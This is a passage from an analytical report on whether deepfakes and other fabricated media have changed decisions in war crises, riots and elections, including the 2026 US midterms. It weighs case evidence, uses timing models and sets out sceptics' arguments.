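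No other case has surfaced. Governments rarely admit to being fooled, and a decision made partly on bad evidence may stay secret for decades. But this was a long war with hundreds of fakes, and many journalists were looking for such cases, so the lack of reports is some evidence that there were no others. Washington did find another use for the fakes. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told Tuquero that the White House seemed increasingly set on linking any setback to Iranian disinformation, which is a form of liar's dividend.

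### A real video in Gabon

During the same war, many people thought that Netanyahu was dead. Some thought they saw six fingers on his hand in a genuine video of 13 March and concluded that the video was AI-made. He was in good health and released more videos within days, but the rumour did not disappear entirely. A similar episode in Gabon seven years earlier, when the country's leader was ill, had much worse consequences.

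President Ali Bongo fell ill on a visit to Saudi Arabia in October 2018 and disappeared from public view. His government gave little information, and it was vague. In December the vice-president disclosed that Bongo had had a stroke. On 31 December the government released a New Year address, filmed in Morocco, in which the president's face hardly moved and he seldom blinked. A political opponent called it a deepfake, and many people agreed. Early on 7 January 2019 a small group of soldiers seized the state radio station and called on the public to rise up. Loyal forces ended the attempt within hours, killing two of the plotters.

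Writers on deepfakes often cite this as the video that caused a coup. Two parts of that story are weak, and the first is the claim that the video was fake. Specialists who later analysed it found no sign of alteration, and a stroke explains the stiff face. Nobody has proved the video genuine, since a lack of detectable editing is weaker evidence than a signed original. But Bongo was alive and appeared in public later that year. In the terms of *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, this was almost certainly a perceived deepfake, one that leads people to reject something true.

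The second weak part is the link between the video and the coup attempt. The soldiers mentioned the address, but their complaint was that it had strengthened doubts about the president's ability to do his job. That complaint would apply equally to a real video of a sick president. The soldiers may also have believed the rumour, and it may have led them to expect more public support than they got, but they had other grievances against a family that had ruled since 1967. Bongo lost power in a coup in August 2023, after a disputed election, with no suspicious video involved.

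The rumour probably affected the timing of the attempt more than whether it happened, though even that is a guess. It seems clearer that the government created the conditions for the rumour. After two months of silence about the president's health, one short recording couldn't reassure the public, who by then had reason to doubt anything official. A live appearance, or visits from opposition politicians and doctors, would have been better evidence than any video.

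### Could a fake start or widen a war?

Concern about fabricated media in war predates the actual cases. A Brookings report on deepfakes in armed conflict lists falsified orders from military leaders as a possible use. The usual argument is that fabricated media could escalate a crisis in two ways. First, a missile can cross from India to Pakistan in minutes, so a government that sees apparent evidence of a launch has almost no time to check it. Second, even if the government isn't fooled, its public may be, and may demand retaliation. A leader who has already promised to be tough then finds it politically hard to back down, and the other side sees the preparations and starts its own.

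As in a bank run, people who know that a report is false may still act on it. If a fake shows the president of country A ordering an attack, he may put his forces on alert in case country B believes it and strikes first, and B will see the alert. A hotline helps because A can tell B directly that the order is fake.

Commanders can check a recording against their own intelligence, but how much this helps depends on how reliably they can detect a real attack. Suppose that during a border crisis a government sees a 1 in 20 chance of an attack that day, and then a recording emerges in which the neighbour's president orders one. If the recording is 20 times more likely to appear when an attack is coming, the estimate rises to about 51%. The generals then check their radar and satellite pictures and see no preparations. If they would detect preparations for 90% of real attacks and wrongly think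 they saw some on 10% of quiet days, the estimate falls back to about 10%. With poorer equipment that would miss half of all real attacks, and the same false alarm rate, it falls only to 37%.

So the reply works well for the United States, but much less well for a state with few sensors or a militia whose commanders follow the war on their phones. It is also weaker against the threat of a surprise attack, because the attacker wants the other side's radar to show nothing.

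It doesn't address public pressure, on which the evidence from 2025 is mildly reassuring. Millions of Indians heard on television that their army had invaded Pakistan, and the next day the government still agreed to stop fighting. The false stories said that India was winning, though, which may have made it easier to stop. A fake massacre would make it harder. Jency Jacob, the managing editor of BOOM, told the Reuters Institute that official pictures of the first strikes had satisfied the Indian audience for a day, so people felt no need to invent any. That fits the rumour formula, so a government can reduce the pressure by publishing evidence early.

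Good intelligence also doesn't help when the decider isn't looking for the truth. On 24 May 2017 hackers planted invented quotations on the website of Qatar's state news agency, in which the emir spoke favourably of Iran. Qatar denied them within hours. Saudi and Emirati media kept reporting them as real, and on 5 June Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt cut off relations with Qatar and closed their borders and airspace to it. They had been quarrelling with Qatar for years, so the quotations were more likely a pretext than a cause. D was longer than V + C, but the correction still didn't prevent the break in relations. The two-clock rule works only if the people deciding would change their minds on learning the truth.

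In a similar case, the Russian state channel NTV broadcast a deepfake after gunmen attacked the Crocus City Hall near Moscow in March 2024. In it, Oleksiy Danilov, Ukraine's top security official, seemed to suggest that Ukraine was responsible. Reality Defender thinks the deepfake was exposed in time to stop Russia from using it as a pretext for a disastrous response. That is hard to believe, because Russia was already fighting a full-scale war and its leaders kept blaming Ukraine without the clip.

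Leaders can be careless too. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, read an invented news story in which Israel threatened his country with a nuclear attack, and he reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power as well. Israel's defence ministry replied that the story was false, and nothing further happened. A badly made website was enough to prompt the minister's threat, without a deepfake. But a military order, unlike a tweet, would have had to pass through people with better information.

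Experiments could test the argument more directly, but there seems to be no published wargame of any size in which players have to deal with deepfakes. The nearest substitute is a crisis game about cyberattacks, which Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran with 580 players for *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. It compared three predictions: that uncertainty about new technology would make players strike first, that it would make them hold back, and that certainty would make them more aggressive. Some teams had a cyber weapon that could disable the enemy's nuclear command system, and some knew their own system was vulnerable. Fear about their own systems gave players no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first. The greater danger came from teams that were confident in their cyber weapon and attacked the enemy's forces more boldly.

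That result counts against the simplest form of the escalation argument, in which confusion leads straight to a first strike. If it carries over to fakes, a commander who is sure a false recording is real is a greater worry than one who can't decide. It may not carry over, because doubting your own command system is a different problem from having just watched the enemy's president declare war, and players in a game don't face a frightened population. A better test would give some teams a faked recording of the enemy's leader giving an order, and vary how many minutes they have, how good their own intelligence is and whether their public has also seen the recording.

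## Protests, riots and elections

A general can ask his headquarters about a suspicious recording, but a crowd has no headquarters to ask, and officials have nobody to brief. Because there is no formal deadline, nobody knows how long a crowd will take to act until it has acted. People in a crowd also decide at different times. A few hundred start, and the rest join in, watch or go home.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how much a riot depends on the people who start it. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins in. If 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the first breaks a window unprompted, the second follows, then the third, and soon all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the first person would riot.

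A fake that lowered that one hesitant person's threshold from 2 back to 1 would turn a broken window into a riot. In a crowd where everyone else had a threshold of 50 or more, the same change would have no effect. So a fake can have a large effect without convincing many people if the crowd is already close to acting. A correction can reach 95 of the 100 people and still fail if it misses the five who act first. Those five are likely to follow the accounts that spread the fake and unlikely to trust a police statement.

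### The minister's house

In August 2025 a fake video spread in Indonesia in which the finance minister, Sri Mulyani Indrawati, seemed to call teachers a burden on the state. Early on 31 August looters emptied her house outside Jakarta. The dates cast doubt on the simple explanation that the video caused the riot.

A video that appeared to show Sri Mulyani calling teachers a burden on the state used footage from a speech she gave at a convention in Bandung on 7 August. She denied the remark on Instagram on 19 August and said someone had spliced together pieces of the speech, according to Tempo's *Sri Mulyani Denies Video Calling Teachers State Burden* (2025). A ministry spokesman told the news agency ANTARA that the video was both a deepfake and an edited excerpt. Splicing doesn't need AI, so it is unclear how much of the video was synthetic.

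The verification delay, V, was therefore at most 12 days, and another 12 days passed before the looting. By the two-clock rule, the denial had plenty of time to work.

Protests also broke out in those 12 days, mainly over a housing allowance for members of parliament worth almost ten times Jakarta's minimum wage. Then a police vehicle ran over and killed a motorcycle taxi driver, Affan Kurniawan. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Elites vs. Ordinary People* argues that his death turned online outrage into street demonstrations. Looters raided the homes of three members of parliament before they reached the minister's house, according to Republika (2025). One of the three, Ahmad Sahroni, really had called people who wanted to dissolve parliament the stupidest in the world. Someone had reposted an old clip of another, Uya Kuya, dancing, and added a caption that falsely tied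 it to a remark that 3 million rupiah a day (about $180) was a small sum.

The minister had also angered people with real remarks, including comments on the low pay of teachers and lecturers and a comparison of taxes with alms (APSN, 2025). VOI's *The Real Burden Of The State Is Corruptors, Not Teachers* accepted that the video was a hoax but argued that the government considers teachers a burden anyway. The fake attributed to her a view that many Indonesians already thought the government held.

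There is another complication. A security guard described two waves of looters, at about 1 a.m. and 3 a.m., to Investortrust's *Looting at Finance Minister Sri Mulyani’s Home Reveals Coordinated Pattern* (2025), which reports that the crowds seemed to act on signals. If somebody organised the raid, most of the looters didn't need to believe anything about teachers. (An organiser would still have wanted a target that the public resented.)

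The fake almost certainly didn't cause the protests. It may have helped make her a target, since she was the only one of the four victims who wasn't a member of parliament, and the protesters' main grievance was members' pay. But her real remark about taxes could also have made her a target. President Prabowo replaced her about a week later.

### The mayor's voice

On 9 November 2023 an account called HJB News posted a recording in which the mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, seemed to swear about Remembrance weekend, say that a pro-Palestinian march mattered more, and boast that the police would do as he told them. The march was due two days later, on Armistice Day. According to the BBC's *Sadiq Khan says fake AI audio of him nearly led to serious disorder*, someone had cloned his voice with AI and made the clip sound like a secret recording. The clip went viral within hours.

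The decision time, D, was about two days, which anyone could have worked out from the public date of the march. By the day of the march, the Metropolitan Police had examined the clip. BBC's *Fake audio of Sadiq Khan is not a crime, says Met* reports that officers called it "artificial audio" but not a criminal offence. Khan's office said a far-right group was amplifying false material. Khan later complained that no social media company had contacted him or the authorities while the clip was spreading.

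Counter-protesters, some connected to far-right groups, clashed with police on the day. Khan said the fake had inflamed the situation and "we almost had serious disorder". He was well placed to judge the mood, but he offered no evidence that anybody came to London because of the clip. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had already called the march disrespectful, and the home secretary, Suella Braverman, had wanted it cancelled. Their statements probably drew more people than the TikTok recording did. The clearest effect of the fake was a spike in hateful comments about Khan.

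Some people stopped defending a recording as genuine but still held the opinion that had made it believable. The man behind HJB News told the BBC that the clip was "what we all know Sadiq thinks". Jeremy Davis, who had shared it with more than 58,000 followers, apologised but said he still suspected that Khan held similar views. VOI made much the same argument about the Indonesian minister.

### A false name

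A text rumour had a greater effect than either recording. On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. Within hours, people on X gave him an invented Muslim-sounding name and claimed he was an asylum seeker who had arrived by boat. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted more than 30,000 mentions of the name on X by the following afternoon. That evening rioters attacked police outside a Southport mosque, and over the next week rioting spread to towns across England and to Belfast.

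Before the first riot, police had said that the suspect was born in Cardiff and that the name was wrong. They couldn't release the real name because English law restricts naming suspects under 18. A judge allowed it to be published on 1 August, partly because silence was helping false stories to spread, but the worst weekend of rioting came after that.

The correction came before the violence but didn't prevent it. It may not have reached the people who started the riot, or they may not have cared. Many of the rioters were angry about immigration in general, and learning that the killer was the British-born son of Rwandan immigrants didn't calm them. The rumour probably directed the first crowd's anger at a mosque that had nothing to do with the attack.

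In both Indonesia and Southport, officials had denied the story before the violence began, so faster fact-checking would have done little. But a crowd's likely targets usually do have an institution to protect them, and it can treat a rumour as a forecast of where the crowd will go. The guard at the minister's house said that only he and a relative's family were inside when the looters came, although raids on three politicians' homes had already shown what kind of address was at risk. Police at the gate would probably have helped more than a second denial. (No riot from 2026 with a synthetic trigger is documented as well as these three cases.)

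### Elections and silence periods

Unlike a riot, an election has a deadline that everybody knows months ahead. The result adds up millions of votes, so a fake normally has to sway thousands of voters to change it, while a riot may need only a handful of people.

The fixed date also lets a faker prepare, and the timing models described earlier predict that fakes will cluster near the end of the campaign. Many countries also have a silence period before the vote, when the law bans campaigning or limits broadcast coverage of the election so that voters can think without last-minute pressure. Candidates and licensed broadcasters must obey the rule, but an anonymous account can ignore it, so a faker knows in advance exactly when the victim will find it hardest to respond.

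The standard election example is Slovakia's parliamentary vote of 30 September 2023. On 28 September, as a 48-hour campaign silence began, a recording spread in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss vote-buying with the journalist Monika Tódová. Both denied it the same day, and fact-checkers found signs of AI. Verification was therefore quick, but the correction probably took a long time to reach people, because the candidate and the broadcasters couldn't campaign against the fake as they could have a week earlier. At the time, Facebook's rules on manipulated media covered video but not audio. There is no reliable count of how many people heard the clip.

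Šimečka's party, Progressive Slovakia, finished second, five points behind Robert Fico's Smer. Some commentators called it the first election that a deepfake had swung, partly because exit polls had put Progressive Slovakia ahead. But exit polls survey people who have already voted, so they should already have reflected any effect the clip had on voting, and the gap between the polls and the result must have another cause. In a 2024 article in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik argued that blaming the deepfake means overlooking better explanations, such as low trust in institutions and the pro-Russian messages that Slovak politicians had spread for years.

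A pre-election silence period can also hinder people who spread fabricated media. In 2017, documents stolen from Emmanuel Macron's campaign appeared online on the last evening before France's silence period. His team issued a statement minutes before midnight, and after that the law discouraged French media from reporting what the documents contained. Slovak broadcasters were under similar limits in 2023, but by then a recording could reach voters without being broadcast. A rule that let candidates and broadcasters rebut a specific falsehood during the silence period would keep most of the period's benefit.

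### A candidate who hadn't withdrawn

On 21 October 2025, three days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin on Facebook showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing that she was withdrawing. It imitated the national broadcaster, RTÉ, and its presenters. Another candidate, Jim Gavin, really had withdrawn on 5 October, which made a second withdrawal easier to believe.

The fake seemed designed to keep Connolly's supporters at home. She said the same day that she was still a candidate, and Meta, which owns Facebook, removed the video. She won with about 63% of first-preference votes. Some people may have stayed home because of the video, but far too few to change the result. The fake was easy to rebut because the candidate and the broadcaster were both available and knew at once that it was false.

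### The American midterms of 2026

Campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads for the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, and Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads, according to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. Many of the ads were mockery and named their sponsor. CCTV News' *美中期选举传言频现 多条被证伪* (2026), a Chinese state report on false claims in the campaign, describes one from Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, in which an AI-made governor and mayor ask people not to talk about affordability. Voters had weeks to judge such ads, so the ads don't fit the idea of a crisis window.

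For weeks, deepfaked celebrities had been telling Americans not to vote for Democrats, in what two Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees called a Russian campaign, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026). Then, on 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video appeared in which a supposed former student accused James Talarico, the state's Democratic Senate candidate, of abusing him.

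The preparation began in September, when someone opened an X account under a real man's name and photograph and left it idle for a month, according to Shalev (2026) in *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico*. Fifteen bots shared the video at once, and an account with 185,000 followers also shared it. More than 850,000 people saw it in the first day, before X suspended the account, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

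The verification delay (V) was about a day. By 21 October, the man whose identity the account used had said he wasn't the person in the video, and Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, had attributed the video with high confidence to Storm-1516, a Russian group. Storm-1516 had spread a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, in 2024, which should have made this one easier to predict.

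Almost 24 hours after a fabricated video accused Talarico of sexual abuse, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot were still repeating the accusation to people who asked whether anyone had made one, according to NewsGuard tests reported by the Council on Foreign Relations. Google's AI Overview repeated it too, citing pages that didn't mention it. A voter who checked the claim could have come away more convinced of it. Copies of the video were still online a week later, some with hundreds of shares, according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026). The same article describes a cruder fake newscast aimed at Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio, which used the name and picture of a former intern.

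#### Voting over two weeks

Early voting complicates the two-clock rule because D is different for each voter. Suppose half of a state's voters vote early, spread evenly over 12 days, and the other half vote on polling day. If a fake comes out during early voting and everyone hears the correction 24 hours later, only about 4% of all voters could have voted in between. If it comes out on the eve of polling day and also takes 24 hours to correct, up to half could have. A fake can't affect people who have already voted, so spreading out the vote reduces the damage that one badly timed fake can do. But throughout early voting, a correction will always reach some voters too late.

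Texas bans political deepfakes in the 30 days before an election, according to PolitiFact, and a breach is a misdemeanour. The Talarico video came out 14 days before polling day, within that period, but a Russian group has little reason to fear a Texas court. The law probably encourages American groups to release deepfakes earlier. Citizens for Sanity, a conservative group, posted AI ads mocking Talarico about six months before the vote. This was legal and left him plenty of time to respond.

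*AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) describes Talarico, who won, as one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year. The video didn't cost him the seat, but nobody knows what his margin would have been without it.

#### Polling day and after

On polling day, a post on X claimed that the FBI had found more than 20,000 fraudulent ballots in a storage locker in Houston, "all for Democrats". It got nearly 10,000 reposts. CCTV News explains that the photographs were real but showed an FBI vehicle marked with the name of the Atlanta office and ballots from San Francisco. The account called itself a comedy account and gave its birthday as 1 April. The FBI said that no such operation had taken place, and Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) published the denial the same day.

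A story like this is unlikely to change many votes, but it can change whether people accept the result. This second period of risk runs from the close of polls until officials certify the count, and delays in counting make it worse. In Westchester County, New York, a real fault in a ballot scanner held up the count until at least the next day and set off baseless theories about Democrats, according to AP's *US Midterm Polls* (2026). The Republican congressman seeking re-election said there had been "no shenanigans". Disputes over results can also lead to riots. The people who stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 had heard two months of false claims about fraud, which had hardly needed synthetic media.

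In Fulton County, Georgia, some voters received text messages with false information about changes to polling places. Nobody knows who sent them or why. Private messages are hard to correct because the verification delay can't end until a recipient complains, and a voter who goes to the wrong place in the last hour of voting may lose the chance to vote. Claims about obstacles to voting are also the kind that professional fact-checkers covered least in 2022.

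The reverse mistake happened in Oregon in October. The Oregon Journalism Project, a news outlet, reported that a viral video of Nafisa Fai, a county commissioner and candidate, was a deepfake. It later retracted the story, and an image it had published turned out to be manipulated, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Oregon Democrats decried a deepfake — then the evidence fell apart* (2026). An outlet that wrongly calls a video fake in the last weeks of a campaign can mislead voters as badly as a faker can, and voters will often trust the outlet more.

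### Foreseeing, answering and undoing

| Case | Time to act | First denial | Reach | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian minister, 2025 | 12 to 24 days | 12 days before the looting | Viral, no reliable count | May have helped make her a target |
| London mayor, 2023 | 2 days | By the day of the march | Viral, no reliable count | Hateful comments; no proof that it drew anyone to the clashes |
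| Southport name, 2024 | About a day | Before the first riot | Over 30,000 mentions on X by the next afternoon | Probably steered the first riot towards a mosque |
| Slovak audio, 2023 | 2 days | Same day, in the silence period | No reliable count | No proof that it changed the result |
| Irish withdrawal, 2025 | 3 days | Same day | No reliable count | Connolly won easily |
| Talarico video, 2026 | 0 to 14 days, depending on the voter | About a day | Over 850,000 viewers in a day | Talarico won |
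| Houston ballots, 2026 | Hours | Same day | Nearly 10,000 reposts | Unknown |

Elections are easier to prepare for than most protests and riots because their dates are known in advance. Campaigns and officials can decide months ahead who will respond to a fake released on the last evening. Some protests also have a set date, as the London march did, so the mayor's office could have prepared in the same way. Nobody could have foreseen the stabbing in Southport or the death of Affan Kurniawan, but police can expect somebody to publish a name or blame someone within hours of such an event.

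Someone can usually answer an election fake quickly, because a candidate knows whether she has withdrawn and the FBI knows whether it has raided a locker. But in 2026, official help with foreign fakes was weak. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had publicly identified Russian videos in earlier elections, but it didn't respond when the AP asked about the videos of Brown and Talarico, leaving companies and academics to identify them. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, report similar gaps at the local level. Researchers who met just before the midterms heard that local election officials need more money and closer coordination with AI companies.

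During a riot, crowds often distrust whoever is best placed to correct a false claim. The Indonesian ministry and Merseyside Police both knew the truth and published it, with little effect. A teachers' union might have been a better messenger in Indonesia because it had no reason to protect the minister.

Insurance can cover property damaged in a riot, but it can't undo the deaths a riot may cause or a family's fear of going home. An election can be reversed in principle. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election in December 2024, after intelligence reports of a coordinated TikTok campaign for the surprise winner, Călin Georgescu. The country voted again in May 2025, but the authorities had barred Georgescu, so the two million people who had voted for him couldn't do so again.

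## Judging whether a fake changed the outcome

For most of the fakes described so far, nobody knows for certain whether they changed what anyone did. A reviewer can usually get closer to an answer by asking five questions.

| Question | Evidence that helps to answer it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Did the deciders see the item, or hear of it from someone who had? | Message logs, link records, early interviews | Counting all views as views by the deciders |
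| Did they believe it, or expect others to? | What they wrote or said before the correction; same-day surveys | Taking comments at face value |
| Did they act before the correction reached them? | Time-stamped orders, calls or withdrawals | Using the time when someone published the correction |
| Would they have acted anyway? | Earlier plans; what similar people did without the fake | Assuming that whatever followed the fake resulted from it |
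| How large was the difference, and did it last? | Prices, balances, turnout or injuries, compared with normal and again days later | Reporting the peak and leaving out the recovery |

A fake made no difference if it never reached the decision-makers, if they neither believed it nor expected others to, or if they would have done the same without it. If they acted after a correction had reached them, either they rejected the correction or the fake wasn't their reason for acting.

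*Fact-checking what matters* (Cunliffe-Jones, 2026) describes a model that fact-checkers have used since 2024 to forecast harm. They ask whether a claim gives a substantively false picture, whether enough people believe it, and whether those people have the means and motive to act. How many people are enough depends on the harm. Thousands of Americans believed the "Pizzagate" story about a child abuse ring in a Washington restaurant, and one of them was enough to carry out an attack there, whereas a boycott needs thousands of people to hurt a large company.

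### What people believed

Comments are a poor guide to belief. In *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, Eilaf Mohamed classified the most-liked comments under posts about Sudan's civil war. One March 2024 post shared an AI-made recording in which the army chief, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to discuss killing civilians. Of 106 comments, 82.1% were distrustful and 9.4% trusting.

The distrust is weak evidence that the public can spot a fake, because only 10.3% of the reasons behind it had to do with AI. The most common reason, at 37%, was distrust of the Israeli news presenter who had posted the recording. Another 16.4% came from people who seemed to accept the recording and objected only to his account of it, so the 82.1% probably includes some people whom the recording had fooled. Mohamed warns that a more realistic fake, released more cleverly, might deceive many more.

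In another post, from July 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that a genuine leaked recording of him was AI-made, and 91.4% of 105 comments rejected the claim. Some commenters argued that AI couldn't yet imitate inside jokes or people talking over each other, which is a weaker argument now.

These comments come from people who chose to reply on X, and Mohamed compared only one post of each kind. A survey by Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, is better evidence. It questioned 378 people who had seen a video of the militia leader known as Hemedti after false rumours of his death, and only 52.6% believed the video was real.

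### Coincidence and cause

If a price moves in the same minute that a fake appears, the cause may be something else. Suppose that a three-minute dip of 0.3% happens by chance about once in a trading day, which contains 130 three-minute periods. The chance that the dip falls in the three minutes after one particular fake is less than 1%, so a match would be good evidence. But a reporter who searches 50 viral fakes for any that match a dip has about a 32% chance of finding at least one by luck. A reviewer should therefore choose the fakes before looking at the prices.

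The timing of the fall and recovery suggests that the Pentagon image caused the dip, though Wu and colleagues write only that the two coincided.

When a crowd has acted, a reviewer can compare people who were the subject of a fake with similar people who were not. Suppose looters raid three of ten politicians who had been the subject of a fake, and three of 30 equally unpopular politicians who had not. At the second group's rate, we would expect one raid on the ten, so the fakes may account for the other two. Finding equally unpopular politicians is hard, because fakers tend to pick people the public already resents.

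### Three incidents

| | Lancaster bridge photograph, 2025 | Pentagon image, 2023 | Video of the Indonesian finance minister, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the deciders see it? | Yes | Some traders did; others may have seen only the falling price | Unknown for the looters |
| Did they believe it, or expect others to? | They took it seriously enough to check | Some probably did one or the other | Unknown, but many people already thought she held that view |
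| Did they act before the correction? | Yes | Yes, those who sold in the first minutes | No, though the denial may never have reached them |
| Would they have acted anyway? | Probably not, unless the earthquake alone called for an inspection | Probably not in those minutes | Quite possibly |
| How large was the difference, and did it last? | Delays to 32 services | About 0.3%, gone within five minutes | Nobody can estimate it |
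| Verdict | The fake changed the decision | It very probably moved prices | Unproven |

The clearest case of a fake changing the outcome is also the one that did the least lasting harm. Network Rail's staff only had to think the bridge might be broken for the photograph to affect their decision.

### Potential harm

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, considers the harm AI fakes do separately from how common they are. AI-generated content now makes up nearly a quarter of everything it checks, according to its *What's the harm?* (2026). *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a joint project between Full Fact and the University of Westminster, applied Cunliffe-Jones's model to 112 AI-made or AI-altered items that circulated in Britain between January 2025 and March 2026.

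They judged that 94 of the 112 items gave a substantively false picture, but only 46 (41%) had a real potential to cause specific harm. The possible harms were in eight fields, including unrest and vigilante violence, fraud, damage to health, and changes in political attitudes. If the 41% held for all of Full Fact's work, AI fakes that could do specific harm would make up about a tenth of its checks. This is only a rough guide, because the items weren't a random sample.

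The 46 cases of potential harm include items that may have contributed to harm and items that merely could, so 41% is not the share of AI fakes that hurt people. The model counts a harm only if research shows that similar claims have caused it before, which excludes far-fetched fears but would also exclude a harm without precedent. Cunliffe-Jones says that getting different assessors to judge consistently is a challenge, and he wants outside researchers to compare the forecasts with what happened.

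### The sceptics' case

Sceptics point out that persuading large numbers of people is very hard. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans chose in general elections. A larger experiment targeted 1.7 million persuadable voters with an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, and the effects were tiny. On this evidence, a single clip is unlikely to have much effect.

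Simon and Altay also argue that people aren't gullible. A meta-analysis covering 194,000 participants in 40 countries found that people are good at telling true news from false, and that their usual error is to doubt true news. People still tend to think that others are easily fooled, which psychologists call the third-person effect. This may explain part of the alarm.

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 uses of AI in the 2024 elections. In 39 of them, nobody meant to deceive. Similar content to each of the other 39 could have been made without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that people seek out falsehoods that fit their worldview, so cheaper production mostly gives the same partisans more to choose from.

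Most falsehoods in 2024 didn't involve AI. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a count for the US election in which cruder fakes were seven times as common as AI-made ones. In PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the security expert Bruce Schneier says that two of the biggest false stories late in that campaign, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief, didn't depend on AI.

These counts are two years old, and the mix has changed since. Full Fact's *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* reports a step change in volume, although the organisation had predicted that AI would play a relatively small part that year. ImageWhisperer's *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) covers 2,189 fact-checked claims from around the world between 1 January and 21 April 2026, a period that included the first weeks of the war with Iran. AI played a part in 31% of them. The sceptics are still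 right that most falsehoods don't involve AI, and the most common type was fabricated text.

The Online Information Advisory Committee (2026), which advises Ofcom, accepts that false information does specific harm to specific people, but thinks overreacting to it may be an even greater threat.

### What averages leave out

The persuasion experiments mostly concern political choices, which depend on loyalties built up over years. Whether a building has just exploded is a simpler question. *Don't Panic (Yet)* notes that people quickly accepted that Russia had invaded Ukraine and that Queen Elizabeth II had died, because they trusted the journalists who told them. A fake that arrives through a trusted source can exploit the same trust, as the false tweet from AP's hacked account did in 2013. So the evidence that one clip rarely changes a vote is strong, but it doesn't apply to how a trader or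 a duty officer reacts to a report of an explosion.

Online video may influence people's politics more than the effects of advertising suggest. For *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), researchers recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and paid some of them to follow particular video creators from August to December 2024. Those who followed progressive creators became more politically engaged and moved to the left on policy. These changes followed months of videos from the same creators, so they are weak evidence of what one fake released on the eve of a vote could do.

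The finding that most fakes don't need AI is a good reason to prefer defences that work against both AI-generated fakes and cruder ones, which can do as much harm.

A sample of fakes can also miss rare disasters. Suppose that 999 fakes out of 1,000 do nothing and one starts a bank run that costs £500 million. The typical fake costs nothing, but the average cost is £500,000. A random sample of 112 would have an 89% chance of missing the one that mattered. Or suppose that none of the 78 cases from 2024 changed a result. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true share of fakes that change a result could still be nearly 4%.

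Sceptics can fairly reply that this reasoning would justify fear of almost anything, because no record can rule out a rare disaster. But the basic mechanism has already occurred in practice. A railway has stopped trains because of a fake, and an American president has had to ask his generals about one. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) supports both sides in part. Most of the deepfakes in that campaign reached only small audiences. Highly realistic ones were rare but drew more engagement than most other types of political deepfake, and the study identifies them as a particular danger at tense moments.

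#### Cases that nobody records

A reviewer who relies on incident databases will miss cases. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the AI Incident Database, which relies on media coverage, with the reports California requires companies to file for every collision while testing self-driving cars. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The two series hardly moved together (the correlation was 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match), and allowing for reporting delays didn't help much.

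No mandatory record of deepfakes exists for comparison. The database held 296 deepfake incidents up to September 2025, but nobody can work out a rate without knowing how many fakes people made in that time. Abraham and colleagues had to use the popularity of eight free software projects as a stand-in.

The gap doesn't prove that large harms are going unseen. Media reports tend to miss minor events and over-represent dramatic ones, so most of the missing cases are probably small. Banks and armies are the exception, because both have strong reasons to keep quiet about a near miss.

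#### Doubt as a harm

If people's usual error is to doubt true news, as the sceptics' own evidence suggests, then a flood of fakes, or of warnings about them, could do harm without fooling anyone. In a YouGov poll for Full Fact, only 3% of people found it very easy to tell a genuine online video from an AI-made one (Gulf Today, *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy*, 2026). *Who Bears the Costs of Fake AI Images and Misinformation Online?* (Russell, 2026) reports on research into the limits and drawbacks of leaving individuals to cope by being constantly sceptical.

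A reviewer can also apply the five questions to a genuine recording that people dismissed, to look for actions they failed to take. This is harder because inaction, such as a village not evacuating, leaves fewer records than a march does. Separating the effect of fakes from the effect of warnings about them is also hard. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* cites the criticism that some training against misinformation makes people more suspicious of everything without making them better at telling true from false.

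### Records that would settle it

For markets, the best evidence would be trading records that identify accounts. They could show who sold in the first minutes, whether those accounts had placed bets beforehand, and how much of the selling came from programs that only followed the price. Before looking at any prices, a regulator could list every viral fake about a publicly traded company over a year, then compare the minutes after each fake with ordinary minutes. If there were no difference, the sceptics would be right about markets.

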